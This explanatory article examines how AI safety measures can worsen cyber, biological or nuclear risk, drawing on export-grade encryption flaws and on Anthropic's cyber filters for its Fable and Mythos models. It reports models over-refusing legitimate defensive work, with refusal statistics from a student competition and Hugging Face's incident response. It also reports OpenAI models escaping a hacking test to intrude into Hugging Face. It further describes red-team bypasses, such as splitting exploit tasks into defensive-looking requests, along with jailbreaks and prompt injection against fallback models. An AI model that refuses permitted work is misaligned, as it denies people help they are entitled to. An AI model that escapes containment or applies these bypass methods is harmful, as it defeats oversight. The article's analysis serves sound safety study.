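# When AI safety measures worsen biological, nuclear or cyber risk

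## How can an AI safety measure make another danger worse?

AI safety measures are the training methods, filters, access rules, tests and legal controls that developers and governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A measure that makes one kind of attack harder may leave people more exposed to another kind, or to disease, or to war. Critics have made this charge against filters on AI models, controls on computer chips and proposals to pause AI development, though the quality of the evidence varies widely. The problem is much older than AI, and one case from the history of encryption happened long enough ago that researchers can measure its effects.

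### Export-grade encryption

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so software makers added a second, weaker mode to their products, called export grade. The protocol that protects web traffic (SSL, later TLS, the "s" in "https") included this mode, which limited keys to 512 bits. According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015), only the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, was meant to be able to break keys of that size. The government later relaxed the rules, but many servers kept offering the weak mode so that old software could still connect. This seemed safe because modern browsers never requested it.

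On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that made browsers use weak, export-grade encryption. An attacker between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message so that it requested this encryption, and the server replied with a 512-bit key. A bug made the browser accept the key although it had asked for a strong one. If the attacker cracked the key, they could read and change everything sent over the connection. Cracking took several hours on ordinary hardware, but servers typically kept the same weak key until they restarted, so cracking one key could expose many connections. Virus Bulletin reported in *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) that researchers did this to the NSA's website for about $100. They could insert content into the site but gained no access to the agency's network.

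Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet for vulnerable servers. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of https servers with certificates that browsers trust would accept the weak mode. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) gives the total as 14 million sites, so about five million were open to the attack. Among the million most popular domains, the share was 9.6%. By a later count, the share had fallen to 6.5% for trusted servers, but only to 8.5% for the popular domains. David Adrian, one of the Michigan team, told Threatpost (2016) that at first "we didn't think anyone supported export-grade crypto".

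A second attack, Logjam, followed the same year. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a different method by which browser and server agree on a key, and it needed no browser bug. The server signs its reply, but the signed part leaves out which mode the server has chosen, so an attacker can pass off a weak key as a strong one. Adrian and colleagues found 8.4% of https sites in the top million vulnerable, and 3.4% of all servers with trusted certificates. Breaking the connections took little computing because 92% of these servers used one of the same two primes. After about a week of computing on one prime, the team could break any single connection that used it in around a minute.

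These figures all measure exposure. The tampering with the NSA's site was a demonstration, and a scan can't show how many people, if any, lost data to criminals.

### Target risk, countervailing risk and four ways they relate

The usual terms for such cases come from *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy edited by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener. The target risk is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger the measure creates or increases. The target risk of the export rules was that foreign adversaries would send messages US intelligence could not read. The countervailing risk was that strangers would read and alter other people's messages.

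Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks into four groups, by whether the new danger is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. The older examples below come from *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), Esty's review of their book, and from Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998). The AI examples are only possibilities.

| Type | Danger | People | Older example | AI example |
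|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | Fuel-efficient cars cost less to run, so people drive more and burn some of the savings. | Work on a safety score also makes the model more capable, and so more dangerous. |
| Substitution | Different | Same | Less chlorine in tap water lowers cancer risk and raises the risk of waterborne disease. | A filter against bioweapons also stops vaccine research. |
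| Transfer | Same | Different | A well-organised town blocks an incinerator, and a less influential town gets it. | Large firms get an AI model that finds security flaws, and hackers turn to small firms. |
| Transformation | Different | Different | A ban on asbestos prevents cancers but removes a good brake lining, and more people die on the roads. | A threat to sabotage a rival's data centre starts a war. |

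*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argues that a researcher who pursues a safety goal by improving a metric can hasten the dangers they want to prevent, because general advances in capability often improve safety metrics too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) concludes that safety has to improve relative to capability before anyone can say that overall risk has fallen. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither passage measures how often safety research has this effect.

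Encryption provides a better-documented example of this kind of offset. Security experts worried about mass surveillance had urged websites to adopt Diffie-Hellman, which protects past traffic even if someone later steals the server's main key. Adrian and colleagues concluded that this advice may have made many servers less secure, because so many relied on the same few 1024-bit primes that a state could plausibly carry out the one-off computation needed to eavesdrop on all of them.

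Some cases fit more than one category in the table. The export rules look like a transformation, since they were aimed at foreign secrecy and exposed ordinary web users to tampering. But those users included Americans and the NSA, which would make the rules partly a substitution. The categories are useful mainly for predicting who will notice a harm. An offset appears in figures that a regulator already watches, but a different type of harm to other people usually does not. Graham and Wiener argue that regulators overlook side effects that are spread thinly across a large group or fall outside their mandate, which Esty considers the most powerful part of their explanation. An AI company, for example, can see attempts to misuse its model, but it can't see when blocking a researcher prevents a vaccine from being finished.

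*The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), by the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz, sorts the same phenomena differently, by how directly the measure causes the harm. Removing asbestos from a building does harm directly, by stirring up fibres. When regulators banned the sweetener cyclamate, the harm depended on consumers switching to saccharin, which was itself later linked to cancer. Many claims about AI policy similarly rest on displacement, the movement of a restricted activity to a supplier or country without the restriction. These claims can be right, but they need evidence about the displacement as well as the restriction.

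### Which measures, and for what purpose

Six kinds of measure matter here:

- Safeguards are any training, filter or access rule that limits what an AI model will do for a user. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge harmful. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. Instead of refusing, a developer may use a fallback, which passes the blocked request to a less capable model.
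- With restricted release, a developer offers its strongest model only to selected users. Trusted access is a scheme of this kind in which vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of how much serious harm a model could do, and testers often run them with the safeguards off.
- Chip controls limit who can buy the advanced processors that supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.
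- Limits on open-weight models apply to models whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's control.
- Enforced pauses would stop or slow the development of more powerful AI, by treaty, by law or under threat of force.

Governments and developers may have mixed motives for several of these measures. Governments increasingly see AI as a source of economic power and military advantage, as the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank, notes in *Converging Risks* (2026). A government can therefore control chip exports as much to hold back a rival's army as to prevent a catastrophe, and the control may achieve only one of these aims. Restricting a model's release protects the public, and it may also suit a developer that is short of compute. Graham and Wiener's definition of a countervailing risk allows for mixed motives, since it requires only that reducing the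 target risk be the "ostensible purpose" of the activity.

The encryption case is also only partly comparable to AI safeguards because the motives differ. The officials behind the export rules wanted encryption abroad to be weak, whereas no developer of a filter against hacking wants hospitals to have worse security. If an AI safeguard does that kind of damage, the damage is unintended, so the developer has a reason to fix it.

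### How AI bears on biological, cyber and nuclear risk

Current AI systems can write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step work. These abilities are all dual-use, meaning they are useful both for protection or research and for causing harm. The problem is most acute in computer security, where a request to find a flaw in a program can read the same whether the user intends to repair the flaw or use it to break in. People and organisations that protect computer systems or public health ("defenders") need much of the knowledge that attackers need.

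In biology, a model that helps a researcher interpret a dataset may also help an untrained person attempt a dangerous experiment. The needs of researchers and attackers overlap less than in computer security, because a biological attack also requires materials and laboratory work. But research on how a pathogen spreads or escapes immunity is useful for designing both vaccines and weapons.

AI affects nuclear risk more through decisions about using weapons than through instructions for building them. Armed forces are adding AI to the systems that inform commanders, and *Converging Risks* warns that AI may leave less time to respond and make already opaque systems more complex. A false alarm involving nuclear weapons is more dangerous when there is less time to check it. States may also fight over AI itself.

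The Federation of American Scientists organises these dangers with a formula that security analysts have long used:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be estimated as threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their abilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the damage if they do. A safeguard could increase risk by lowering one factor while raising another. Suppose a filter deprives attackers of help and cuts threat by 20%, but also slows repairs and raises vulnerability by 30%. If consequence stays the same, risk rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). If vulnerability rises by only 10%, risk falls by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). These numbers are invented, and real ones are scarce. Much of the argument about AI safeguards is about which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

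### Three questions for every case

People can easily claim that a safety measure has backfired, so it helps to ask three questions about each claim. Did the harm occur, or is it a prediction? Would it have occurred without the measure? Was it larger than the harm the measure prevented?

Wiener lists about ten cases in which protective measures seem to have caused injury, from police chases to flood levees, but he does not vouch for them and says some are no doubt exaggerated. He also thinks that three decades of risk regulation almost certainly helped more than they hurt.

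A side effect that has only been predicted still deserves some weight. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (2020), Wiener points out that societies cannot learn by experience about disasters that would end civilisation, so they have to take precautions beforehand, and that those precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own. But predicted side effects have to meet the same standard as the dangers that AI safety measures target, many of which are also predictions. A critic who dismisses an AI-assisted pandemic as speculative, for example, cannot then treat an equally speculative side effect as established.

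Many of the harms attributed to a safety measure look smaller when compared with what would have happened without it. People who clean up toxic waste sites sometimes die at work, but Wiener observes that only the difference in risk between that job and the one the worker would otherwise have had should count against the clean-up rules. Similarly, if an AI model refuses to help a programmer with a security repair and another model gives the answer ten minutes later, the safeguard has caused a ten-minute delay. The same reasoning also reduces the safeguard's estimated benefit, since an attacker can switch models too. Restricting a technology can prevent at most its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

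A safety measure can cause real harm and still be worth having if the harm is small enough relative to the benefit, as car airbags show. According to US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers by 1997, or about 79 lives saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five saved for each death. Both kinds saved more people than they killed, but most people would accept only the first ratio without asking for a better airbag.

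Sometimes a harmful side effect turns out to be very small when examined. Ground-level ozone damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light, and in 1999 a US appeals court ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to take the second effect into account. The agency did so and judged the extra skin cancers and cataracts negligible compared with the benefit of cleaner air, though two economists objected that it had given the evidence too little weight. Rascoff and Revesz, who recount the dispute, complain more broadly that analysts who look for harmful side effects seldom look for helpful ones. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, for example, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz propose adding a search for such benefits, which they call ancillary benefit analysis, to Graham and Wiener's method, risk tradeoff analysis. They read Graham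 and Wiener's 1995 book as defending the neglect of side benefits, but Wiener later wrote that it had called for counting them. Whichever reading is right, listing only the harmful side effects will make any measure look bad.

Researchers measured the exposure from export-grade encryption, but losses to criminals remain unknown. Without the export rules, there would have been no export-grade mode to force browsers into, though browser bugs and neglected servers prolonged the danger long after the government relaxed the rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exposure outweighed whatever the NSA learned from weakly encrypted traffic, because such intelligence gains mostly stay secret.

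## Do filters against hacking misuse weaken defenders?

AI developers put filters on their models because a model that can find and exploit software flaws could help criminals break into computer systems. The filters also block security workers, who have complained about this. In July 2026, for example, filters blocked a company that was investigating a real intrusion. But there is little evidence so far that a blocked request has made a breach worse, and the developer with the best-documented filters has since made them much less likely to block harmless work.

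### How a cyber classifier decides

That developer is Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models. In June 2026 it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone and has strong filters for hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes how the hacking filter works:

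1. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A classifier reads the flagged conversations.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and either lets the conversation continue or blocks it.
4. On most of Anthropic's products, the fallback for a blocked request is an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

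Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and then added attacks that other AI systems had devised to get past it. Anthropic gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

None of these steps reveals who the user is or what they intend. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", where persistence means staying on a machine after a restart. The question might come from a defender who has found a program on a server or an attacker who plans to plant one there.

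In early July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the four kinds of request that it wants the filter to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software, stealing data | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a system by attacking it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Blocks |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
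| Benign | Installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents, taking malware apart | Should allow, but blocks some by mistake |

The second row covers a lot of ordinary professional work. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and the testers' requests look like an attacker's because testers imitate attackers. Anthropic accepts that only the context separates the two, and it plans to keep blocking such requests in Fable until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

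### Why Anthropic blocks requests it believes are harmless

Many of the blocks in the lower two rows are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Classifiers make mistakes, and fewer dangerous requests get through if only those that look very clearly safe are allowed. The margin also limits what attackers gain from some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filter unlocks a request in the margin, which is probably harmless, so the attacker gains almost nothing.

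Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the extra false positives to frustrate users, but accepted them so it could offer the model's other abilities to the public.

Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests if attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. On average, it stops 9.5 malicious requests and about 2,000 harmless ones, or roughly 210 harmless requests for each malicious one. If the developer makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it stops 0.4 more malicious requests and about 3,000 more harmless ones, or about 7,500 harmless requests for each extra malicious one. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter for a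 rare kind of misuse.

Blocking 210 harmless requests for each malicious one is still worthwhile if stopping the malicious request prevents more than 210 times the harm of blocking an average harmless one. Most blocked users lose a few minutes or get a slightly worse answer, while a malicious request could be one step in an attack on a hospital. But averages are a poor guide to the case that worries critics most, a defender who needs an answer during an attack.

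At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and most of the users it covers presumably never asked about security. People who work in security triggered the filter far more often. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security group, complained that it rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Another security veteran, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger it. A practitioner in SecurityBrief US described tests in which requests involving CVEs, the standard reference numbers for known software flaws, often went to the older model. Anthropic had tuned the filter to err on the side of blocking, which is consistent with these anecdotes.

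The filter then became stricter, apparently for very little benefit. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. On that evidence, the added risk was close to zero, although Anthropic was not a neutral judge because the US government had restricted its model over the report. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

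### Refusals in a student competition

The most systematic evidence on blocked defenders comes from three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama, the only open-weight model of the three, 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", against 11.2% of requests without them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack) and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none of those for log analysis.

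The models refused students more often when their requests included a sign of authorisation, such as a mention of the competition or the defending team. The refusal rate was 21.8% for these requests and 11.6% for the others. It was 50% for requests that also contained a suspicious word. When the researchers had the requests with signs of authorisation rewritten to remove those signs, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers often make them.

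These refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, including "potentially malicious". A helpful answer about malware could easily contain that phrase, so the count may be most inflated for the tasks where it is highest. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the automatic search had flagged 50%. Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper bounds.

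The 2.72 figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. The paper describes the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but the requests were different, and those with attack vocabulary may have asked for riskier things. One student wanted a tool that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds. The model refused, then helped after a slight rewording. An attacker could use that tool unchanged, so it isn't obvious that the refusal was the mistake.

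The exact rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Campbell and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models' own safety training, whereas Fable's blocks come mostly from separate classifiers. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1, with those classifiers off, refused none of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The finding about authorisation may no longer hold either. Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and Anthropic treats this as a fault because attackers can make the same claims.

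Professional teams could face refusals more or less often than students. They have other tools, and some can apply for versions with fewer restrictions, but they also handle far more real attack code, which filters are designed to detect. The study also does not establish whether refusals harmed anyone's defence. Campbell and colleagues mention comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score but report no result.

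### The refusals at Hugging Face

A professional team ran into the problem in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its systems. The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and the company's responders wanted to use an AI model to work out what it had done.

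Hugging Face's team started with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because it involved submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on the company's own machines. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) later identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Fable's fallback is also an Opus model, so it would not necessarily have helped.

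These refusals were errors by Anthropic's own standards, which class log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign. The list of categories was already public by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The stricter classifier had gone into service only two days earlier, which may have contributed to the errors.

Hugging Face has not said how much time it lost to the refusals, but the dates limit it to about three days. The attack ran from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July, and the company's disclosure on Thursday 16 July said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. The detection, the refusals and the first analysis with GLM-5.2 all happened in that period, most of which came after the attack had ended. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected. A delay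 at that stage can still matter, because responders need to know which passwords and keys an intruder has taken, but nothing in the public record shows that the refusals let this intruder do more damage.

A less prepared defender, such as a hospital, might have fared worse because it had no substitute ready. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 only a month earlier, and Hugging Face knows more about running open models than almost any other company. Defenders also have good reasons to use a local model that are unrelated to filters. Hugging Face noted that its method kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on its own machines, and the security training organisation SANS thinks a local model sometimes makes more sense for this kind of work.

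Some commentators drew a much broader conclusion than Hugging Face did. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. His business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restricting them. Yet his company's disclosure describes the episode as "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The company advised defenders to test a model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

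### How much do the filters slow attackers?

Filters that block some defenders could still help defenders overall if they hinder attackers more. The filters do well in laboratory tests. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks when testers did not try to evade them. An outside partner also tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and could not get the model to comply with any harmful one-off request.

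Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's filters. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It got no working exploits from Fable 5.1 alone, but it got four with the help of a second, weaker model. The testers split each job into requests that looked defensive or educational, and the second model supplied the steps needed to turn the results into an exploit. The ambiguity between defensive and offensive requests therefore helps patient attackers as well as harming defenders, because a filter that allows ordinary defensive requests will also allow an attack that has been split into such requests. Anthropic thinks the weaker models could have done about as well without Fable.

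The filters withhold substantial capability. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, while Opus 5 did so in 131. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but its hacking requests go to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic concludes that it helps an attacker no more than Opus 4.8 would. The filter therefore cancels the newer model's advantage for attackers who depend on Claude, but it has less effect on those who can use an open-weight model with no filter.

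There seems to be no good estimate of how many real attacks the filters have prevented or delayed. Some evidence suggests that attackers find commercial models worth the effort of getting past the filters. According to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), attackers in recent breaches tricked models by disguising their requests as legitimate defence work. Developers therefore can't solve the problem simply by trusting users who say they are defenders.

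Sending blocked requests to an older model creates another security problem. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a file or web page so that an AI model will read and follow them. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's analysis of the Fable 5.1 launch, describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to hijack the model this way. The filter sent 64% of the requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack was against the fallback. None of the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself was compromised. This comparison somewhat overstates Fable's advantage, since the filter presumably sent the fallback the requests that looked most like attacks. Even so, the filter can move a user to a model that is easier to hijack just as someone is trying to hijack it, which is an offset in Graham and Wiener's terms.

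Defenders of the filters have a good reply to much of this criticism. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic was never going to give the public an unfiltered Mythos. Without the filter, users would have had only Opus. A security worker who gets Fable most of the time and Opus for the rest is better off than that, at least if they can afford Fable's higher price. This argument works well for the June launch. It is a weaker defense of the size of the margin, because Anthropic soon found that it could block far fewer harmless requests.

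### Retuning the filter

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced a 60% cut in false positives from its cybersecurity safeguards, a figure also reported in ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’*. As part of the change, Fable 5.1 now lets anyone search source code for flaws, but it still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches users. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, but attackers often don't.

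To test the new filter, Anthropic sampled real security-related conversations with two older Claude models and had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. Anthropic then tested both Fable versions against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model per attempt and could back up after a block to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. If that result is right, many of the earlier blocks hindered defenders without measurably improving protection.

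The 60% figure leaves out some of the people with the most reason to complain. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the filter was not supposed to make it. The filter is supposed to block penetration testers even when they have a client's permission and are doing nothing harmful, so those blocks aren't counted as false positives.

The filter also kept interfering with work unrelated to security. paddo cites results from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards was triggered.

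The next version, Fable 5.2, followed in November. In early testing, its cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% compared with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The two cuts can't be multiplied together, because the September figure covers false positives and the November figure covers all blocks. But if malicious requests are nearly as rare as in the example above, almost all of the blocks removed in November were on harmless requests. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, so professionals who do that work have to apply for access to Mythos or use another model.

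## What happens to defenders when strong cyber models are restricted?

Fable's filters let the public use a powerful model with its hacking skills held back. Before Anthropic had those filters, it kept such models from the public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the series, only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before criminals had anything similar. In June the US government imposed a much tighter restriction, which stopped anyone outside Anthropic from using the next two models for two weeks. There is little evidence that this endangered defenders, although security leaders warned that it did. Many defenders were already learning of flaws faster than they could fix them.

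### The case for a head start

A model that finds a flaw in a browser can help both the browser's maker and attackers, but attackers can't use the flaw once the maker has repaired it. If software makers get the model first, attackers who later get a similar one will find fewer flaws to exploit. How much this helps depends mostly on how long the head start lasts and how quickly the makers can find and repair flaws. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

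Anthropic gave out the model through Project Glasswing, which launched on 7 April with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

Almost everyone else had no access. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, and in June it added about 150 members, many of them from such industries. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but the enlarged programme reached far less than 1% of them.

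Exclusion matters less than that figure suggests, because a hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, provided the hospital installs the update. But the hospital gets no such help with programs its own staff wrote or equipment from a manufacturer outside the programme. Hackers may turn to those targets as the large firms become harder to attack, though this is still a prediction.

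In April, outsiders also got around the restriction by using information from a data breach to access the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

### What Mythos added

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, treats finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it as separate skills. The improvement in writing exploits was large. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

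The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited networking software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Mozilla, by contrast, repaired 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

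Epoch thinks Mythos's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious. Mythos can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, which saves experts a lot of time. If Epoch is right, defenders without Mythos can still find most flaws but have to work harder to sort them, while attackers without it lack the skill that improved most. This is a fairly good argument for restricting the model, at least until other developers catch up.

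### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on Tuesday 9 June, and had switched both off by Friday night.

The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, that its researchers had got past Fable's filter. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs.

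Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised it with White House officials on a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down.

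The formal order came at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

The order was legally new. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Since 2009, the department had advised companies that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Mayer Brown accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to justify a licence requirement for every foreigner.

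### The government's reasons

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous for the general public, and Fable was the same model with filters. A partner that both sides trusted reported a way to bypass them. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Sacks said the government imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the bypass.

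Officials were also worried about China. They had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with Mythos access had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Axios' *They screwed us*. Anthropic's side said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had revoked its access without needing the threat. A source quoted in Albergotti's (2026) *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* said the June order rested partly on suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks.

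Anthropic disputes much of this. It says officials gave it no details of the threat and did not mention Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Acting quickly was defensible given what officials had heard. If the filters had failed, attackers could have done irreversible damage over a weekend. Fox Business reported that the bypass unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, and an official who believed that report would have been right to be alarmed.

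But Moussouris describes something much milder, and her description fits Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same. She is not a neutral judge, since she publicly opposed the order and Anthropic chose her to read the report. However, she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the department that issued the order.

The bypass was also no reason to restrict Mythos 5, because its vetted users already had a version with fewer filters. The suspicion about China could justify that part of the order. American users lost Mythos only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users, and officials may not have anticipated this.

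### Access returns

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but Fable remained unavailable. At the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained to block Amazon's technique. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

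### Did the suspension weaken defenders?

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter against the order. It had more than 40 signatures by the Sunday, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 a few days later. Signatories, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

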